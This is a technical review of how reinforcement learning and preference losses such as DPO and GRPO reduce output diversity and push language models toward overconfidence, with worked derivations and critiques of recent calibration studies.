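Developers of reasoning models often replace the reward model with an automatic checker that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The objective is the same as in RLHF, but the simpler rewards make a loss of variety easier to measure. One measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that training often raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k for larger k, and attributes this to the reverse KL penalty or the absence of any penalty.

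In theory, reverse KL should preserve the variety of correct answers. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed and the odds between its correct answers unchanged. But a language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, and the objective can then favor a more accurate policy with less variety. The objective scores each policy by its accuracy minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy, so at a small enough β any gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of variety.

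One of his examples has five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is 93% accurate and close to the filtered model, and another is 98% accurate but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064.

Dymetman tested the mechanism on sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence counted as correct if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference policy was correct about 35% of the time. The trained model chose each token based only on the previous one, so it could not directly make the last token match the first. Dymetman computed every gradient exactly, without sampling. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it could produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

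The collapse had causes besides the restriction on the model. A model conditioned on both earlier tokens, which could therefore represent the filtered model, also collapsed at small β when training started from the reference policy. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse.

As a remedy, he suggests fitting the policy to the filtered model with forward KL, which differs from using forward KL to penalize drift. The model family is so limited that greater variety reduces accuracy. The restricted model that fits best by this measure covers all the correct sequences much better than the collapsed model does, but it is correct only 39% of the time, whereas the collapsed model is almost always correct.

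GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and adjust the rewards. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation, picks the most familiar good answer z as an anchor and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The bonus for rarity exactly cancels the reference policy's preference among good answers, so they all become equally likely at the optimum. An answer fifteen times rarer than the anchor needs a bonus of β log 15, which is 0.0027 at β = 0.001. In the reported experiments, the method improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules, with either forward or reverse KL.

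A larger set of experiments suggests that collapse can eventually destroy accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained small Qwen and Phi models with five methods: GRPO, two variants of it, and GRPO with either a KL penalty or a penalty based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats the trained and reference policies symmetrically. Accuracy on contest mathematics rose for a while and then fell abruptly. They trace the fall to the loss of distinct solution strategies, and prove that under either penalty the policy can still put nearly all its probability on one strategy if that strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to β. Under reverse KL, if four strategies start out equally likely, an advantage of 5.7 times β gives the best one 99% of the probability. The theorem does not explain collapse among strategies that earn the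 same reward.

Their remedy prompts the model with four different solution methods per problem during training and adds a term that stops any method from growing faster than the others. On AIME 2026, a 30-problem contest, it raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 43.3% under GRPO to 56.7%. The prompts alone left GRPO at 43.3%, so the balancing term seems to be essential. With 128 attempts per problem, the advantage over the best other training method grew to 32.6 percentage points, which is consistent with the model having kept more strategies. On a multiple-choice science test, concentration did not necessarily reduce accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the format, because a single strategy can reach most of the answers when there are only four options.

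### Collapse while maximizing the average reward

Without a KL penalty, training tends to widen the gap between equally good answers. In the idealized model of Sinha and colleagues, the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. If two good answers have the same advantage of 0.4 and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the rate is 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08 in favour of the more common answer.

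For equally good answers, the paper goes too far in calling the resulting divergence exponential and inevitable even with KL regularization. As bad answers become rarer, the advantage of the good ones shrinks toward zero and the divergence slows. The equation also has no KL term, and adding one changes the policy that training ends with. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* includes a test with 100 possible actions in which two separate groups of 25 earned the same reward. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β the researchers tried.

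The same test shows that the source of the training signal can matter more than the penalty. In self-distillation, a copy of the model receives one of the model's own correct answers as an example and scores new attempts. Common answers serve as examples more often, and the copy scores attempts higher when they resemble its example. The self-distilled policy collapsed onto one of the two groups at every β because, even at the optimum, this signal favours answers that were already common.

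However, regularization at ordinary strength may still fail to keep a policy's outputs spread out. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy that used every path equally often would reach the first destination 83% of the time. A policy trained using GRPO with a bonus for randomness found both destinations early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time.

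Their remedy divides each reward by the frequency of its outcome within the group of sampled answers. This cancels the factor p in the update, and the policy settles at outcome probabilities proportional to the rewards. On the grid, both destinations stayed about equally common. They also tested language models, using a KL penalty in all runs, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for many different valid hypotheses. The share of valid hypotheses that the model found rose from 16.0% to 43.9% for causal graphs, from 31.6% to 90.0% for three-dimensional structures, and from 9.5% to 60.7% for Boolean rules. In a search for drug-like molecules, the method found 1,580 distinct candidates above a strict quality threshold, while an established method found 418 using the same number of evaluations.

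Matching probabilities to rewards lowers the average reward when the rewards differ. With three answers that have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, the policy would give them 48%, 43% and 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.88 instead of the 1.0 it would get by always giving the best answer. The method also has to count how often each outcome occurs. With only four samples per problem, it found 17.6% of the causal graphs, barely more than plain GRPO. Counting is even harder for open-ended text, where two replies are rarely identical, so someone must first decide which ones are the same answer.

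## Why can learning from comparisons reward overstated confidence?

DPO's loss is proper for the comparison label, so at its minimum σ(βρ) equals the chance that a rater prefers the first answer. The probabilities that the policy states in its answers can still differ from its own estimates. A proper scoring rule uses the size of a forecast's error to penalize exaggeration, but a comparison records only which of two forecasts came closer to the truth.

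### Contests for the best score

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters predict one event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first forecaster believes the event has probability 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. By her own estimate, exaggerating worsens her expected Brier score by 0.0225 but quadruples her chance of winning the prize.

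The second forecaster then has a reason to report a probability above 0.95. In a 2007 model by Lichtendahl and Winkler, which Witkowski and colleagues summarize, two forecasters care partly about a proper score and partly about beating each other. Wanting to beat each other typically leads them to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball results reasoned this way. He explained that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the same incentive in Metaculus forecasting tournaments that pay only the top few places.

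Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest picks its winner without using chance, honest reporting cannot always be strictly the best strategy. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some dishonest reports must do as well as the honest one.

### From contests to preference pairs

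A preference pair compares two responses, and either one can be preferred. The following example is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a model produces two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. After the outcome is known, a developer labels the forecast closer to it as preferred.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
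| Squared error of 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Squared error of 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 in squared error | 0.08 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| Advantage of 0.9 if a win counts +1 and a loss −1 | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The forecast of 0.9 has the larger average error but wins 70% of the comparisons. Its losses are rarer than its gains but four times as large, and the label doesn't record their size. Ranking the forecasts by log score or absolute error would not change any labels, because every sensible rule for a yes/no event gives the better score to the forecast nearer to the outcome.

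With these two forecasts, a uniform reference policy and β = 1, DPO's target policy gives 0.9 in 70% of its answers. At β = 0.1, it gives 0.9 about 4,800 times as often as the other forecast. A forecast of 0.95 would be preferred to 0.9 just as often as 0.9 is preferred now, and the same holds for 0.99 against 0.95.

For a whole pool of forecasts, let F(q) be the share of the pool below q. If the event has probability p, a forecast of q beats the lower forecasts when the event happens and the higher ones when it does not, so (ignoring ties) its average win rate is

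p · F(q) + (1 − p)(1 − F(q)) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)F(q).

If the pool is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F(q) = q, and the win rate equals the expected score under the linear rule. Under that rule, the best report is 1 whenever p is above one half. DPO and IPO both favour answers with higher average win rates, so both favour the most extreme forecast on the likelier side.

Regularization can hide this exaggeration. With an evenly spread pool and reference policy, IPO's target policy gives an event with a true chance of 0.7 an average forecast of 0.57 at β = 1 and 0.88 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.3 the average is 0.70, which matches the true chance only because the pull toward the reference happens to cancel the exaggeration. The two don't cancel for an event with a true chance of 0.9, where the same β gives an average of 0.82.

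The derivation assumes that the two forecasts differ only by chance. If the model forecast 0.9 because it used a relevant news item that it had not used when it forecast 0.7, the comparisons also train it to use such items. Training on ranked forecasts can therefore improve accuracy while encouraging exaggeration.

Randomizing the labels could remove the incentive to overstate confidence, as lotteries do in contests. Suppose the developer marks a forecast as preferred with probability one half plus half of its lead in Brier score. The forecast of 0.9 would then win 48% of its comparisons with the honest forecast of 0.7, so the honest forecast would be slightly ahead. But the signal is weak. At β = 0.1, DPO's target policy would choose 0.7 over 0.9 only 69% of the time.

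### When a contest is nearly truthful

Contests with many events can work better. Suppose each event has a true chance of 0.7, and one forecaster always says 0.7 while another always says 0.9. The forecaster who says 0.9 wins if more than 80% of the events happen. The chance of this is 70% with one event, 15% with ten (plus a 23% chance of a tie) and about 1% with a hundred.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that two forecasters who choose their reports strategically to win will report almost honestly if they are closely matched, each with roughly a 20% to 80% chance of winning. The other events must also leave enough uncertainty about the total scores. A forecaster's chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with her score on any one event, so maximizing that chance is nearly the same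 as maximizing the score, and a proper score rewards honesty.

A forecaster who is far ahead of her rivals gains by understating her confidence. Suppose her rivals know nothing and always say 50%, while she predicts each event correctly 90% of the time. If she honestly states 90%, she wins when more than 70% of the events go the way she expects, but if she states 70%, she wins when more than 60% do. Monroe and colleagues show that adding more events does not remove this incentive. They also expect exaggeration to return when there are several strong forecasters, because each must then beat the best of the others.

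Preference data usually meet only one of these conditions. Two answers sampled from the same policy are closely matched, but each label normally concerns a single question, so there are no other events to smooth the chance of winning. Collecting more labelled pairs doesn't change this, because each pair is judged separately and training never adds up scores across pairs. A developer could come closer to the theorem's conditions by having the model forecast many events in each answer and comparing the answers' total scores.

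### Forecasting models trained on comparisons

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) trained models on this kind of pair. They had two 14-billion-parameter models, Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, make two forecasts for each of a set of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They then ranked the forecasts by distance from the outcome and trained the models on about 9,400 pairs using DPO with β = 0.1.

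On 2,300 later questions, the average squared error fell from 0.221 to 0.200 for Phi-4 and from 0.212 to 0.197 for DeepSeek-R1. Control models trained with random rankings reached 0.214 and 0.212, so the models learned something from the outcomes. The forecasts also seem to have become more extreme. For DeepSeek-R1, the share of questions with a squared error below 0.05 rose from 23.2% to 32.8%, while the share with an error above 0.5 rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. Both shares also rose for Phi-4.

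Better knowledge would also justify bolder forecasts, and the paper reports no calibration measure that could separate the two explanations. Its error counts do give a minimum accuracy for the confident forecasts. A squared error below 0.05 means the model gave the actual outcome a probability above 78%. Forecasts that gave the wrong outcome that much probability are all among those with errors above 0.5. DeepSeek-R1's forecasts with more than 78% confidence were therefore right at least 79% of the time after training. If their average confidence was about 80%, they were not overconfident, but if it was 95%, they may well have been.

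The paper suggests that squared error mitigates overconfidence because it penalizes large misses more heavily. The Brier scores used in the evaluation do penalize large misses more heavily, but the training labels showed only which of the two forecasts ranked higher.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that comes closer to isolating the effect of discarding the size of errors. The model's reward for each forecast was the negative squared error, which is a proper score. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of the forecasts for the same question and divides by their standard deviation. With two forecasts per question, the division would turn every difference into +1 and −1, as in the last row of the table above. With the four used in the experiment, it still gives a question with tiny errors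 as much influence as one with huge errors.

The model trained this way put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. This fits the derivation, but dividing by a small number also enlarges the rewards relative to the KL penalty, so weaker regularization may explain part of the difference. Turtel and colleagues also trained a DPO model for comparison. Among the models trained on 10,000 questions, a ReMax model had the best calibration, with an ECE of 0.067. ReMax is a reinforcement learning method whose training signal still reflects the size of the errors.

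Memorization can also make forecasts extreme. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that training on outcomes can push forecasts toward 0% or 100% after enough passes over the same questions. Once a model has memorized the outcomes, even a proper score rewards extreme forecasts on those questions. The DPO experiment used four or five passes, so its bolder forecasts may be partly due to memorization. To separate the two effects, researchers could train one model on ranked pairs and another on a proper score, using the same questions and number of passes, and compare their calibration.

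### Judges who prefer confident wording

Most preference data contain no outcomes to check the answers against. A person or a reward model picks the better answer, and how confident each answer sounds may affect the choice.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four preference datasets and a reward model trained on them. They searched the texts for expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", and hedges, such as "I think". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. Raters were biased against hedging but did not favour expressions of certainty, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts.

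That is enough to encourage overconfidence, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw the beginnings of an AI system's answers to hard questions about capital cities and decided whether to rely on them. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look up the answer instead about 90% of the time.

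The dataset counts alone do not prove that raters are biased, because hedges may accompany weaker answers, which a fair rater would also reject more often. The reward model gives stronger evidence, since the researchers could vary the wording directly. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average reward of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged wording corresponds to a 99.7% preference for plain wording, far stronger than the differences in the datasets.

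In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test of reward models, and added a random confidence score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, even when the benchmark marked that answer as the worse of its pair. A model trained with DPO showed the same bias when the researchers used its log-ratios as rewards.

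The bias persists in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the top-ranked model on a current benchmark, on questions from four datasets. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. All five models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

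Even a judge who always followed the ideal ranking would encourage overstated confidence. Suppose a policy's answer to a certain kind of question is right 70% of the time. The direct version beats the hedged version whenever the answer is right, so it wins 70% of the comparisons. As with forecasts, the policy learns to drop the hedge from every answer that is more likely right than wrong. It still learns to hedge answers that are more likely wrong if the judge is unbiased, but it may not if the judge dislikes hedging.

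### Why another loss leaves the bias in place

Suppose two answers are equally accurate but 60% of raters prefer the one that sounds more confident. Every commonly used loss then pushes the policy towards the confident answer, and the choice of loss and β determines only how strongly.

No other choice of f would do better, because f depends only on the margin and the label. If a second group of raters preferred the same answer just as often, but because it really was more useful, the two groups would produce the same data, and any loss would lead to the same policy for both. A loss that removed the first group's preference would therefore remove the second's too. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also expect the problem to remain whether developers use DPO or SLiC.

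The Savage loss does not help either, because it gives very little weight to labels that contradict a confident policy. If most raters dislike hedging, those labels come from the minority who rewarded it, so the loss further reduces that minority's influence.

Removing the bias requires information that the original labels don't contain. Leng and colleagues kept DPO's logistic loss and added comparisons that favor high confidence scores on better answers and low scores on worse ones. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that answered directly, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.177 to 0.051 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 0.291 to 0.104 on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Further training on the same answers without the added comparisons lowered ECE only to 0.116 and 0.212. On SciQ, a set of science questions, ECE rose from 0.085 to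 0.097 with the added comparisons.

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models instead. They averaged each model's internal representations of hedged answers and of direct answers, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the component along that difference before the model computed its reward. All five models then gave higher rewards to direct wording on questions where they had ranked the answers correctly, and to hedged wording where they had not. Their average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

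## How much does preference tuning raise overconfidence, and is the loss to blame?

A chat model is usually more overconfident than its base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. But the chat model has also gone through supervised tuning on example answers, preference tuning, and often reinforcement learning, and it uses a new prompt format. Comparing the two models therefore doesn't show how much the preference loss contributes to the difference in overconfidence.

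*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) credits Kadavath and co-authors with showing in 2022 that a language model can judge its own claims when a researcher asks it whether an answer is true and measures the probability it assigns to "true". OpenAI's GPT-4 report then documented that RLHF harmed calibration. Few developers have published calibration results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

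### The measures disagree

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured confidence in four ways on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, each in a base and a chat version. The table gives the average ECE.

| Measure of confidence | Base models | Chat models |
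|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an answer | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Phrase chosen from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The chat models did worse on every measure, by 0.16 to 0.22. But the choice of measure matters even more, since the base models' stated percentages were less well calibrated than the chat models' token probabilities. This is partly because the models judged all four options one at a time for the last three measures. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, the model's confidence in the four totaled 198% to 315% on average, depending on the measure, although only one option could be right.

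Another way to measure confidence is to ask a model the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) grouped sampled answers by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but chat models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

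The proposed explanation for base models' calibration is that they train on the log score. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Making the answer a little less likely would lower the loss, and training would probably find such a simple improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how often it will give each answer. When it reasons step by step it often can't, and in the experiments such reasoning broke the calibration of base models too. In a comparison between a base model that answers at once and a chat model that reasons first, an effect of reasoning would therefore look like an effect of tuning.

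Agreement across samples measures how concentrated a policy's outputs are, ignoring differences in wording. Any training that concentrates the policy on fewer answers therefore raises confidence measured this way, and the model becomes overconfident unless its accuracy rises to match.

### Base models against their chat versions

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured gaps. The study tested five base models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families, along with their chat versions, on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities and counted an answer as confident if that mean was at least 0.95.

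| Model | Confident errors, base → chat | Confident answers that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Chat models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models, both because they gave more confident answers and because a larger share of those answers were wrong. The chat version of Qwen3 8B gave 3.6 times as many confident answers as the base model, and the share that were wrong rose from 2.6% to 25.6%. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 98.6% as real mistakes.

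Asking again doesn't expose most of these errors. In ten more answers sampled with some randomness, the Mistral chat model gave the same wrong answer about 68% of the time. The researchers also tested whether variation in meaning across samples could separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC, which is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for chat models, where guessing would score 0.5.

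The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities can be higher than the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens, the first with probability 0.86 and the others certain, its probability is 0.86 but it scores 0.95. The cut-off is therefore easier to reach for names with several predictable tokens.

Part of the rise in ECE may come from lower accuracy, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. The chat models' accuracy was 8 to 11 percentage points lower, which for Mistral Nemo could explain about 10 of the 25 points by which ECE rose. But the paper is inconsistent, because its breakdown by question set shows accuracy rising after tuning, though ECE still rises sharply. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that accuracy rose by nearly 5 points on average and ECE by 16, so lost accuracy is unlikely to be the main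 cause.

### The prompt format

Chat models normally receive questions inside a chat template, which separates the user's words from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the chat models without the template. When they measured confidence from the answer letter, tuning alone raised ECE by 13 points, and the template added less than 3 more.

The template made a much bigger difference to the confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted:

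| Model | Base | Chat model, no template | Chat model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

The paper concludes that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. The counts barely support this for Mistral and don't support it for the other two models, because removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The bare prompt also lacked the two worked examples that the base model had received, so the template was not the only difference. The counts also differ from those in the main comparison (the Mistral base model has 63 confident errors here and 97 there), so it is unsafe to compare figures across the paper's tests.

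A chat model's stated confidence also depends on whether an answer is presented as its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how confident they were in it. On MMLU, confidence was higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, by 16 points when measured by the probability of "true", 18 points when stated as a percentage and 27 points when chosen from a list of phrases. For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers suggest that models treat having generated an answer as evidence that it is correct. The weights are the same in both conditions, so a change of framing can produce a gap as large as those that other studies attribute to training. The experiment doesn't show what causes the bias, which may be unrelated to the preference loss.

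### Which stage of training raises confidence?

Supervised tuning alone can harm calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning, which trains on example answers, not preference pairs, generally weakened calibration, and that more training steps usually made it worse. The effect varied with the dataset.

Some developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage, which lets researchers see when confidence rises. Huang and colleagues followed Tülu 3, a tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The entropy in the table measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens.

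| Stage | Confident errors | Confident answers that were right | Entropy of the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| Supervised tuning | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

DPO added the most confident errors, but supervised tuning had already quadrupled them and caused the largest fall in entropy. The last stage used no preference loss and still added 231 confident errors. Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so length can't explain the trend.

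Answer length does confound the results for a second series of models, from Mistral 7B to Zephyr. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO, while typical answers grew from 3 tokens to about 11 and then to 30 or 40. The researchers attribute the fall to full sentences, which can be worded in many ways, and this pulls the average token probability below 0.95. They rely instead on first-token entropy, which fell at both stages. But a model that begins most replies with "The" also has low first-token entropy, whether or not it knows the answer.

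These series show when overconfidence rises, but the training stages differ in both data and objective. Xie and colleagues reduced the difference in data by training one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, in three ways on the same questions from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence by the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

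| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper concludes that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was already overconfident. The results show that supervised tuning corrected this overconfidence, but GRPO and DPO did not. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the DPO model's average confidence rounded to 100% in nine of ten equal groups of answers, although accuracy in those groups ranged from 76% to 96%. When a model's confidence is almost always near 100%, its ECE is close to its error rate. Its ECE therefore falls whenever it answers more questions correctly, even if its confidence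 is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

In these unusual preference pairs, the chosen answer was the one used in supervised tuning. For classification and yes/no judgments, the rejected answer was a wrong label picked at random. For mathematics and trivia questions, it was an empty string, which trains the model to favor a correct answer over no answer, but not over a plausible wrong one. No rater was involved, so the overconfidence can't have come from raters preferring confident wording.

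For the classification pairs, it is possible to work out what DPO aims at. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and let p(y) be the chance that option y is correct. Option A beats B in proportion to p(A), and B beats A in proportion to p(B), so the preference probability is p(A)/(p(A) + p(B)). This is a Bradley-Terry model with reward log p(y), and DPO's target policy is

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β).

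With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, π equals p and the model is perfectly calibrated. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.05, which raises p to the twentieth power. If one of two options is right 70% of the time, the target odds in its favour become about 23 million to one. Training stops long before the odds get that high, but it pushes towards them, and the starting policy here was already overconfident. The logistic curve is not at fault here. At β = 1 the squared loss would do worse, because the model would choose the likelier option only 60% of the time, making it underconfident.

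### The preference-collapse account

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that does blame preference training. Models tuned with RLHF or DPO tend to favour the chosen answer more strongly than raters do:

π(chosen)/(π(chosen) + π(rejected)) > η.

They call this preference collapse and argue that it extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

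The inequality is to be expected, because DPO's target policy exaggerates the raters' preferences when β is small, and single labels exaggerate them further. The doubtful step is the claim that this exaggeration spreads to option letters, since ordinary preference pairs compare whole replies. As evidence, Xiao and colleagues report ECEs of 0.14 to 0.20 for four tuned models on a mixture of three multiple-choice tests. But they chose these models partly for their poor calibration, and left out the official Llama 3.1 8B because it was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. They also infer the collapse from the same high ECE that it is meant to explain.

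One of their comparisons does support a version of the account. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's token scores by one constant, which flattens its probabilities without changing their order. It removed 42% to 60% of the ECE in the four models, so much of the miscalibration is a general sharpening of preferences the model already had. The formula above shows that DPO with a small β should produce this sharpening.

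But preference collapse can't be the whole explanation, because confidence in Tülu 3 also rose during supervised tuning, before the model had seen a preference pair, and again during reinforcement learning with a checker. A direct test would need held-out pairs, each judged by many raters. Researchers could then measure how much more lopsided the policy's split is than the raters' at each checkpoint, and see whether ECE rises with that difference.

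### Changing only the loss

In principle, the training objective alone can determine whether a model becomes overconfident. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models on the same synthetic data with several reinforcement learning methods. Standard GRPO produced an ECE of 0.239. Removing the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation lowered ECE to 0.002 and left accuracy at 75.1%. Experiments that compare preference losses this way, using the same model and preference pairs and measuring calibration, seem to be very rare.

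Huang and colleagues come closest to testing whether the loss is to blame. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one pass over 3,000 preference pairs and changed the loss, β or the dataset. SimPO drops the reference policy, averages each answer's log-probability over its length and adds a target margin between the chosen and rejected answers. Their own method, Bounded DPO, uses the logistic loss until z reaches a cap and is flat beyond it. The cap is lower where the reference policy is less certain.

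| Training | Confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.378 |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.390 |
| Bounded DPO, β = 0.1 | 1,580 | 47.7% | 0.361 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| DPO, β = 0.1, other dataset | 1,718 | 47.5% | 0.362 |

These differences are small. The largest rise in ECE is 0.033, compared with 0.281 between the Mistral base and chat models. Bounding the loss lowered ECE by 0.017 relative to DPO, and raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered it by 0.019. Changing the dataset from UltraFeedback to the HH-RLHF dialogues produced more confident errors but a lower ECE, so the direction of the effect depends on the measure. Comparing SimPO with DPO gives little evidence about curvature, since both use the logistic function and they differ in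 other ways.

A single pass over 3,000 pairs is mild training, though, and the model had already been tuned. The shape of the loss mattered more in a ten-pass run. ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 under DPO and from 0.279 to 0.363 under the bounded loss. After eight passes, DPO had produced 2,409 confident errors and the bounded loss 1,559. Single labels should produce this difference, since only the bounded loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Yet ECE still rose two thirds as much under the bounded loss as under DPO. Accuracy held steady and confident errors fell slightly, so the added overconfidence presumably lay below the 0.95 cut-off.

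None of these runs used IPO, KTO (which learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad) or the hinge loss. Controlled comparisons of such losses usually measure accuracy. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and many of its variants, five times each, and tested it on school mathematics. IPO scored 52.4%, KTO 50.5% and DPO 49.8%, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, differed significantly from DPO. Despite its name, *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calibrates the scale of the implicit rewards, not the model's confidence.

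A decisive experiment would take one supervised checkpoint not yet trained on preference pairs and train it separately with the logistic, squared, hinge and Savage losses. The Savage loss is included because it has the same link function as DPO's logistic loss but a different shape. Each loss would need its own range of β so that researchers could compare policies at the same distance from the reference policy. Each setting would also need several runs, since DPO's accuracy in the mathematics test had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs.

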